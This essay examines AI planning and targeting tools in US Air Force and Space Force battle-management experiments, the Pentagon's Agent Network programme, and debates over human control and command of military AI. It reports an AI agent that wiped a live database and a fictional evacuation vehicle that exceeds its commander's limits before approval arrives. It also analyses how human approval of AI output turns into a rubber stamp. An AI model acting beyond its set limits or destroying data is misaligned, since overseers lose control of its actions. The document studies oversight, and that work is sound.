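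Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle. In Claude's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An operator who doesn't know the sensor's limits could easily approve that plan. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the events, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that one cause was missing data. In some experiments the Air Force had not supplied weather data, whereas a person would have considered the weather without being told. A longer list of plans doesn't protect against this kind of error, because every plan on it may have the same fault.

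Officials nevertheless reported that the software's error rate was about the same as people's. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund estimated that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and required complete plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Evaluators rated 97% of an AI system's plans viable, against 48% of those that people took about 19 minutes to make. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) attributes the 97% to the best of the tools. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so the figures compare the winning software team's tool with people's typical performance.

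Ohlund acknowledged other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The operators had an hour for problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One operator, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew. They also had about 20 pages of new material to read beforehand, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund said "the computer does not forget," whereas people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

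Some of this counts in the software's favour, since a real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems. A more serious qualification is that the planning time of under a minute presumably excludes the winning company's work cleaning and translating the data. A headquarters would need somebody to repeat that work whenever its data changed.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The score of 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the fault Claude described. The Air Force did not observe any hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but a plan without them can still ignore the weather.

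Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If the other 12 steps take several hours, saving 18 minutes on this one hardly changes when the aircraft take off.

### Joining the tools together in 2026

The team took on that problem in its next experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), in May 2026. MASH combined the three decisions from the earlier events. Software from one company identified what could be done about an object, software from a second matched weapons to those actions, and software from a third built the full plans. Space Force personnel worked alongside the Air Force battle managers, and both groups looked for flaws in the tools' reasoning and reported any they found to the programmers sitting behind them.

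Such a chain can save time at each step, but it can also carry an error from one step to the next. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73% of cases. A person who sees only the finished plan would have to trace a bad result back through software from three companies.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports the most informative figure from MASH, which comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, it completed five or six in about that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. This figure includes the time people took, unlike the eight seconds from DASH-2. But it is one captain's account, and the team had gained a week's practice. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still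 under way and that initial trends pointed to much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

The Air Force reported on another DASH event in September 2026. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew through baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, while other software measured both in real time. The scenario included changes to the rules of engagement, which govern when a force may attack. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures. In it, Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Human choice should matter most on these problems, but they are also the hardest to score because evaluators cannot simply mark a plan as viable or not.

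### The missing measurement

In an interview for the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, a psychologist who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on DASH, made the team's central claim that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently." Testing this requires comparing how people alone, the software alone, and people choosing among the software's options score on the same problems.

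The Air Force has published the first two for DASH-3 but not the third. For DASH-1, it published how much faster people decided with the tools, but not whether they decided better. DASH-2 ended by directly comparing people working alone with people working with software, and researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, so the Air Force probably has much of the missing evidence. But its published quality figures describe the software's output before anybody chose from it.

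Taken at face value, the 97% and 48% support letting the software plan. They don't show that the result improves when a person chooses among its plans, as the team proposes. A person who makes worse plans than the software might also be worse at choosing among them. That needs testing, since recognising a good plan can be easier than inventing one.

### What a person adds to a better planner

Whether checking helps depends partly on how many bad plans an officer catches and how many good ones the officer rejects by mistake. Suppose the software makes 1,000 plans, of which 970 are viable, and an officer checks them all. The officer catches 20 of the 30 bad plans but also rejects 50 good ones. This leaves 920 good plans, 10 bad plans that the officer missed, and 70 rejected plans that need replacing.

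If the officer writes the replacements and 48% of them are viable, about 34 will work, bringing the total to 954 viable plans, fewer than the 970 the software produced alone. If the software supplies the replacements and 97% of them are viable, the total rises to 988. A person can therefore improve on a very good planner by rejecting some of its plans, but can make the result worse by writing the replacements. Officers working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48%, which would narrow the difference.

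The second result holds only if the new plan doesn't have the same fault as the old one. If the 20 bad plans failed because the software had no weather data, their replacements would probably fail too, and the total would be just under 970. The officer's check would not help until somebody supplied that data.

Checking helps much more when the software is weaker. If only 700 of the 1,000 plans were viable, an officer with the same rates of success and error who wrote the replacements by hand would raise the total to nearly 780. So as the tools improve, the case for having a person catch faulty plans weakens, unless that person has information the software lacks.

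Another reason for people to choose is that several plans may be viable but carry different risks, so the right choice depends on the commander's intent. Authority also matters, and better software would not change who holds it. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager cannot order an attack in space or cyberspace and can only prepare options for a commander who can.

### How long it takes to judge ten plans

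None of the published results gives the time people spent judging the plans, but Claude's figures allow an estimate of how long they could spend before losing the gain in speed. People needed 16 minutes to make three plans, and the software needed eight seconds to make ten. An officer who reads all ten saves time only by spending less than about 95 seconds on each. At one minute per plan, the whole process takes just over ten minutes, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast as planning by hand, instead of 120 times. At three minutes per plan, it takes half an hour, almost twice as long as planning by hand.

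Three minutes is a reasonable time to allow for finding a subtle error. To catch the infrared mistake, an officer must know which sensor the weapon uses, find the forecast for the target at the time of the attack, and decide whether the cloud matters. The officer could save time by looking for faults that all ten plans share, or by reading only the first two or three. However, people under pressure may not notice such faults.

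Nobody can read all 300 options for each problem, which would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each, so the software has to rank them. The DASH-2 tools did so according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. An officer who picks from the top three rejects the other 297 plans without seeing them, so the choice depends mostly on the ranking, and therefore on how somebody has weighted speed, safety and other aims.

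The team expects to move further in this direction. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human in the loop as someone who takes part in creating the decision. With a human on the loop, Ohlund says, the computer makes all the recommendations, sorts them and puts them in order, and the person will "just make some final decisions." The term usually means instead that the system acts unless a person stops it. Finney said in the same article that a human will always be the final decision-maker. Both statements can be true, but making a final decision from a short list compiled by software is a much smaller task than the one battle managers perform today.

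### Agent Network

The Pentagon is now applying the same division of labour beyond the Las Vegas experiments. Its digital and AI office (CDAO) leads Agent Network, the programme launched in June 2026, with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a company whose software coordinates AI agents. CDAO plans to start with a common framework for agents and to put the first targeting agents into service within a year.

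In the DASH events, battle managers usually started from a tasking someone gave them. Agent Network's agents search the incoming intelligence themselves, so they would help select the problems as well as propose answers. A commander who can reject a bad option on the screen still cannot choose a response to something the agents never reported.

The Department of War promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and says the programme will uphold US legal and ethical obligations. When it announced the programme, the department did not say how many options a commander would see at once or how much time there would be to judge them. Those details matter because an operator's mere presence doesn't guarantee human oversight, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI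 Systems In Military Command and Control* warns (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

Outside opinion on the agents is divided. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Sikka argued that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing for each token, the fragment of text it handles at one step, and so must fail at tasks that need more. This is a weak objection to agents, which can work through many steps and pass calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But Pashkov worried about confident agents running without limits, a log or a person responsible for the decision, and gave the example of a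 company whose agent had wiped a live database.

In November 2026, Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence official, said that AI had proved effective at recognising targets but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). If he is right, analysts will still need to check the reasoning behind Agent Network's options, and a commander who receives those options within seconds will have to wait for that check or decide without it.

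Supervising the agents may be harder than supervising their proposals. A Defense Department intelligence security official who does not work on the programme told Defense One that many offices were starting to use agents and that staff could build their own. The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

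## The case for building human control into the whole system

An officer who picks one of ten plans controls that choice, but other people have already decided which data the software receives, how it ranks the plans and how long the officer has to read them. Supporters of a third view want human control to begin with those earlier decisions. They argue that an armed force controls a model mainly by deciding which tasks to delegate to it and within what limits, who supervises it, what the supervisor can see and how the supervisor trains.

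Armed forces already spread their decisions over many people. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, cites an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the strike itself. A program that only labels ships as friendly or hostile works early in that chain, but a commander several stages later may open fire because of a label. Anyone who asks only who approved the shot will overlook the engineer who chose the training images and the officer who decided that the labels needed no second check. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) likewise combines human control with design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life.

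### Why people want human control

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Applying either rule requires knowledge of the particular situation. In a case from Afghanistan discussed by van Diggelen and colleagues, Taliban fighters fire from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers below don't know whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it under fire or withdraw, and the legal principles offer little help in choosing. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges forces to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The legal argument therefore supports an informed judgement about each attack and a means of stopping it, but it doesn't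 require the person who makes the judgement to be the one who fires.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they were free and able to make it, knew enough, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. An officer with four seconds to approve a strike may not meet most of these conditions, even if the log clearly records the approval. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that such an officer becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. This is a reason to have people make decisions early, with time to deliberate, rather than give approval at the last moment.

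People can catch errors that machines miss, which is the usual safety argument for human control, but they also make errors of their own. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, it fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately accepted responsibility, and now argues that people must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat because it calls for judgement about intent and context. On safety grounds, the incident counts somewhat against that position, because a trained person had full control and still made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. Safety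 is therefore a reason for testing systems, limiting where they may operate, providing a means of stopping them, and having people and machines check each other.

Effectiveness can count for or against human involvement. According to Van Diggelen and colleagues, armed forces want autonomy because an enemy may jam the link to the operator, events may move too fast, or there may be too many robots for the available people. In those situations, requiring human approval for every action could lose the battle. Effectiveness favours involving the operator when they have information that the model lacks, such as the state of a bridge. Better software could eventually remove the safety and effectiveness reasons for human involvement, but it would not by itself provide a person who can answer for an attack.

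### What makes control meaningful

In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The phrase spread without an agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reviews, from 2019 and 2020, which proposed four elements that existing definitions share: operators need training and clear information; they need a way to intervene and enough time to use it; engineers must design and test the system so that it behaves predictably; and people must be accountable for it from design to retirement. Most of this work happens before anyone uses the system.

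Van Diggelen and colleagues offer a stricter definition, in which people make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may still carry out a decision that a person made earlier, as a guided torpedo does. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound is harder to classify. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat is harder still, because it has more freedom to interpret its orders. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave the boundary to expert judgement.

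Taken literally, this definition rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Software that ranks 300 attack plans influences which one an officer picks. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues accept software that analyses courses of action as joint work between person and machine, and suggest that explanations could keep the officer from trusting it too much or too little. If explanations do not have that effect, much decision-support software would not meet the definition.

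Van Diggelen and colleagues also distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. Prior control leaves time to think but relies on a forecast of the situation. In real time, people have the facts but may have only a few seconds to decide. The researchers therefore want people to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and to keep real-time control for late adjustments.

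### Methods for designing control

Value-sensitive design starts from what the people affected by a system care about and where those values conflict. Van Diggelen and colleagues tried it with eight soldiers and a simulated robot dog. The robot was unarmed and had abilities that the researchers expected robots to have in about eight years. The soldiers walked on a treadmill in virtual reality as they took part in a search for victims after an explosion in a block of flats, with a second attack still possible. A week later, they discussed conflicts between values, such as civilian safety against troop safety and speed against care.

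Some of the soldiers wanted human control, but not if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight. The researchers therefore required the next design to have fewer messages and give a better view of where the robot was and what it was doing. They saw making decisions in advance as a way to reduce the messages. The soldiers also pointed out that a robot whose cameras sit 70 cm above the ground may miss a victim whom a standing person would see, and that an enemy who notices the robot knows that troops are near.

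The exercise was small, and it did not test whether the new requirements gave soldiers more control. Only soldiers took part, although van Diggelen and colleagues recommend including representatives of civilians, whose safety and privacy were at stake in this mission.

Developers can also learn what users need by working beside them. US Transportation Command had developers embedded with its staff in 2026, much as programmers worked alongside battle managers at the DASH events. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, developed in a similar way. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas and added functions as needs arose during the war, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Working closely with users probably makes a tool more useful, but it does not guarantee human control, because busy users tend to ask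 for fewer interruptions and a developer can respond by removing a confirmation step.

A team design pattern is a reusable template that sets out who does which task and when work passes between team members. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate several patterns with a surveillance drone that may come across civilians. In one, the drone flies low by itself while an operator watches. When civilians appear, the operator takes over and decides whether a thorough search matters more than their privacy. In another, a person decides before take-off that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone applies the rule. The operator then doesn't have to watch, but the pattern works only if the drone can recognise civilians.

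The drone could also only detect that a situation may be morally sensitive and then ask the operator. Again the operator is free to do other work, but never hears about the cases the drone fails to detect. In the most ambitious pattern, the drone weighs the values and chooses its own height. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this controversial and say the technology is immature. They also write that patterns support human control but don't guarantee it, because someone still has to make sure the operator is ready when the work arrives.

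Task limits restrict where and when a system may act. A force might allow armed ground robots on an open battlefield but ban them from towns, where they are more likely to meet civilians. Ramos similarly accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. For a weapon that is both very destructive and unpredictable, there may be no acceptable conditions, in which case the limit amounts to a ban.

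An override is useful only if the operator understands the situation in time. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a bad handover to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. Devitt gives the example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean by itself for long periods until people take over remotely to avoid a collision. Devitt suggests that such a vessel's log could condense the uneventful hours and highlight changes, such as a failed sensor or an unfamiliar object, so that the person taking over does not have to read through days of routine entries.

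### One pattern aboard a warship

The Goalkeeper, a Thales naval gun system that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles, shows how decisions made in advance can work together with the ability to stop the system at a late stage. It can fire by itself, but Van Diggelen and colleagues report that crews use this mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

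Before a patrol, the captain, the weapons officer and a legal adviser decide when the gun may fire automatically. They allow it only far from the coast and shipping lanes, and only against objects that fly faster than 250 metres per second, stay below 100 metres and are heading for the ship. The height limit is needed because airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second, though never that low. The captain also sets aside a corridor for returning friendly aircraft, where the gun may not fire. The permission expires after six hours, so someone has to reconsider it.

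During the patrol, the operator's screen shows whether automatic fire is on and when the permission ends. For each fast object, it also shows which of the conditions are met and how long remains before the gun fires. Suppose the radar detects a missile 12 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. It would hit the ship in 40 seconds. The gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, five seconds before impact, so the operator has 35 seconds to intervene. If the radar first detects the missile at six kilometres, the operator has only 15 seconds.

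Nobody can reconsider the ship's rules in 35 seconds. Under this pattern, the operator only has to supply a fact that the captain could not have known in advance. For instance, the radio operator may have just heard from the pilot of a damaged friendly jet that is coming back low and fast outside its corridor. The operator can then hold fire against that jet alone or switch automatic fire off altogether, but neither command can stop shells already fired.

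The ship now approaches a strait full of fishing boats, where the captain's permission for automatic fire does not apply. The software tracks the ship's position and can end automatic fire at the boundary, but it should warn the crew well beforehand. Otherwise, they might have to take over just as a missile appears. Within the strait, a person has to approve each shot. If approval takes 20 seconds and the crew has only 15 seconds to fire, it will come too late to protect the ship. The captain has to weigh that risk before entering, so the choice of route is also part of human control.

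### From human control to human command

Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control", which they take to mean direct supervision with the power to intervene, is the wrong aim because it is badly suited to war. Supervision depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows down machines that armed forces buy for their speed. Many Western armed forces already profess mission command, a philosophy in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. Under the alternative, "meaningful human command", the subordinate could be a machine. Accountability would then rest less on one operator's ability to intervene and more on the whole unit's system of delegation, training and rules.

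Their example is a fictional medical evacuation. A commander entrusts an unconscious soldier to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle starts raising too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2% to 3%, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message, which does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the vehicle is already partway along.

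Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate. It was probably the right decision for a wounded soldier, but the commander's approval came too late to affect it. If an armed machine had exceeded its limits in the same way, the commander's disapproval afterwards could not have undone an attack. The commander had also given no instruction for a lost link, although jamming makes that one of the easiest problems to foresee.

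An advance control directive could fill that gap. Devitt took the idea from medicine, where people record which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide. Before a military operation, people with the authority to do so would decide, with expert advice and without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do in future circumstances. They would first get to know the system through its development, training, exercises and simulation. A simulation could slow down a cyber defence so they could examine each decision, or speed up a long undersea patrol so they could see the system's pattern of behaviour. For a swarm, they could study the results of many fast test runs. The directive would work as an explicit contract, and after an incident investigators could compare it with what the system did.

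For the evacuation, such a directive might allow a detour of up to 10% if the vehicle loses contact and the soldier is stable. Beyond that, it might require the vehicle to return to the last place with a signal and ask for instructions. Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with the idea of human command but would give machines more freedom. Their machines would work out actions from the commander's intent and could pass parts of the mission to other machines.

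One weakness of the medical analogy is that a patient's directive gets much of its authority from concerning the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk who have not agreed to it. The commander's directive can help show who is responsible for an attack, but it cannot make the attack legitimate the way consent makes treatment legitimate.

Mission command also relies on qualities of human subordinates that machines lack. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and can be tried for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot share in mutual trust, but think one-way confidence in a tested machine may be enough. They also warn that soldiers may mistake a quirk of the software for loyalty. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of how its reward function weights familiar data, and the soldiers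 could easily think it prefers the sergeant.

There is little evidence that machines are ready for this role. In 2020, Robert Bunker judged them only partly suited to shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", but they rely heavily on their fictional vehicle, which illustrates what they mean by initiative without showing that a real machine would exercise it well. They also overstate the contrast with control, because van Diggelen and colleagues already count decisions made in advance as control and do not demand constant supervision.

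### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do without its operator, not by its hardware. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revised directive bans no particular weapon. The earlier version did not require a human in the loop either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that anyone proposing an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials unless an exemption applied.

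The 2023 version of the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including software inside a weapon that points out or prioritises targets for its operator. It does not cover most decision-support software. Its rules on design, testing and review do not apply to a separate program that drafts plans or ranks targets for a staff, although the laws of war still bind the commander who acts on that program's output.

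This may be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. Commanders at every level remain personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis.

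Proposals to extend the directive differ in scope. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. As worded, that would cover a program that directs a group of armed drones by itself, but not a target list that needs an officer's approval. The House Armed Services Committee's bill is broader. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes wording that covers systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, including planning and the choice of targets and weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Clark's concern is that ordinary planning involves many specialists who check one another, while it is almost impossible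 to see how an AI system reached its plan.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill on 8 December. The defence act for 2026 already imposes a narrower requirement. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, and give its reasons and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

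The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for more than the US directive does. Devitt reports that it wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on those that target people. The Dutch defence ministry has committed to meaningful human control and, when van Diggelen and colleagues wrote, did not envisage arming robots like the one in their study. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording allows different arrangements in a headquarters and on a ship, but it also allows governments to disagree about what a given context requires.

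### When the situation changes

The main objection to deciding in advance is that military plans rarely survive unchanged, as the soldiers in the Dutch study pointed out. A rule written for an empty road may be dangerous once refugees are using it. An enemy can study the rules and exploit them, for example by sending a missile along the corridor a ship set aside for friendly aircraft. Limits can also become outdated when the software improves. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions in time.

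Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that planners can foresee many of the likely changes, write an instruction for each what-if scenario, and leave late adjustments to people on the spot. A convoy's instructions might cover a blocked bridge, a lost link and civilians on the road. This helps with single problems, but there are soon too many combinations for any planner to cover. Ten conditions that may each be true or false produce 1,024 possible situations, and the enemy may create one that is not on the list.

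Planners therefore also need a default for cases they did not foresee. A supply convoy can usually stop and wait for instructions, and a surveillance drone can climb. Planners can set strict limits for these systems in advance, because these defaults do little harm. The warship and the wounded soldier have no harmless default, since holding fire may lose the ship and waiting may kill the patient. In those cases somebody has to decide beforehand which mistake would be worse, and review that decision whenever the mission, the enemy or the software changes.

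## The case that human approval is often not control

Steering a model, choosing among its plans and setting its limits in advance all give a person some say over what it produces. Sceptics question how much control that gives. They argue that good automation changes a person's work in ways that would make almost anyone, however careful, a poor check on it. Witnesses made a version of this argument to Congress on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

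### How approval loses its force

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to an operator, who then got less practice but still had to take over when something went wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that long use weakens the skills and awareness that oversight requires. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because people can't make them well enough, people are badly placed to judge whether those decisions are right, and so the "human monitor has been given an impossible task."

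Attention falls as software improves because errors become rarer. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 proposed targets a day and needs five minutes to check each one properly. If the software is wrong once in 20 cases, the analyst comes across an error about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the analyst comes across one about every 83 hours of checking, or 20 working days, and most people would check less carefully by then.

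The better tool may still be safer. An analyst who catches none of its errors lets one through every 20 days, while an analyst who catches 80% of the worse tool's errors lets one through every two days. But armed forces rarely buy faster software to process the same number of targets. If the daily list grows from 50 to 1,000, the inattentive analyst lets through one error a day, twice as many as the careful analyst did with the worse tool, even though each proposed target is fifty times less likely to be a mistake. A careful analyst working alone could not do much better, because an eight-hour shift allows 29 seconds per target.

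Agents add to the load by sending users permission requests at many steps of a task. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users who repeatedly approve them develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. These users are also doing their own work while they judge whether each step is accurate and safe. Much of the evidence on agents comes from software developers, who can often undo a bad change. A targeting staff has more reason to be careful, but it also works under more pressure.

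People also agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research on anchoring that Mitchell and colleagues cite. An analyst who starts from a satellite picture has to work out what a building is, whereas one who starts from an entry labelled "military headquarters", with coordinates and a suggested weapon, only has to decide whether anything looks wrong.

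Some questions about a strike never appear on the operator's screen. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser answers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser answers whether they should. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or turn a local community against the force that depends on it for information. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein makes a similar point about that war, saying that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. Officers could correctly approve every strike on a list without anyone having decided that the list served a purpose.

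The last step in the argument concerns blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system acts as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases was the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A control room light showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. Much of the early criticism fell on them.

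Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that an officer with only seconds to approve a strike could become a scapegoat in the same way. If the officer takes the blame, the organisation has less reason to repair the design. However, Elish's idea doesn't show who is at fault in a particular case. Sometimes the operator was negligent, and blaming them may be correct.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to classify what its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Official inquiries established the main facts.

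In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They were in the loop, but they could not easily get the information that would have corrected the classification. Their training had also dealt more with recognising threats than with false alarms.

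The second case is a less clear example of human approval. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, and the people involved thought a launch still required another step. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

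A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. That approach made sense against heavy missile attacks, but in this war the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. How much responsibility lies with the software, the training or the faulty identification signal remains a matter of judgement. A crew without automation could also have mistaken an aircraft for a threat, but the mistakes that led to these launches began with the automated system.

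### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Its main sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each suspect before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026) recalls in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the magazine described the officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system with an error rate of up to 10%.

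The Israeli military disputed this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software organised intelligence about people the military might attack, but they disagree about whether it picked out those people and whether officers properly checked them. The military's statement about its rules could be accurate even if some officers ignored them, so it does not by itself refute the officers' account.

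If the account is right, a person was in the loop for each target but could check very little. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a man's voice in a recording, but not to find out whether he belongs to an armed group. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, although the military did not attack everyone on the list.

Intelligence officers also misidentified people before such software existed, but they could hardly have produced a list of that length by hand within weeks. The officers also described choices that commanders made, including how many civilian deaths to accept in an attack on a junior militant, and better software would not have changed those choices.

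### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By late September the US military had not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so most of what is known about the software's part comes from unnamed officials.

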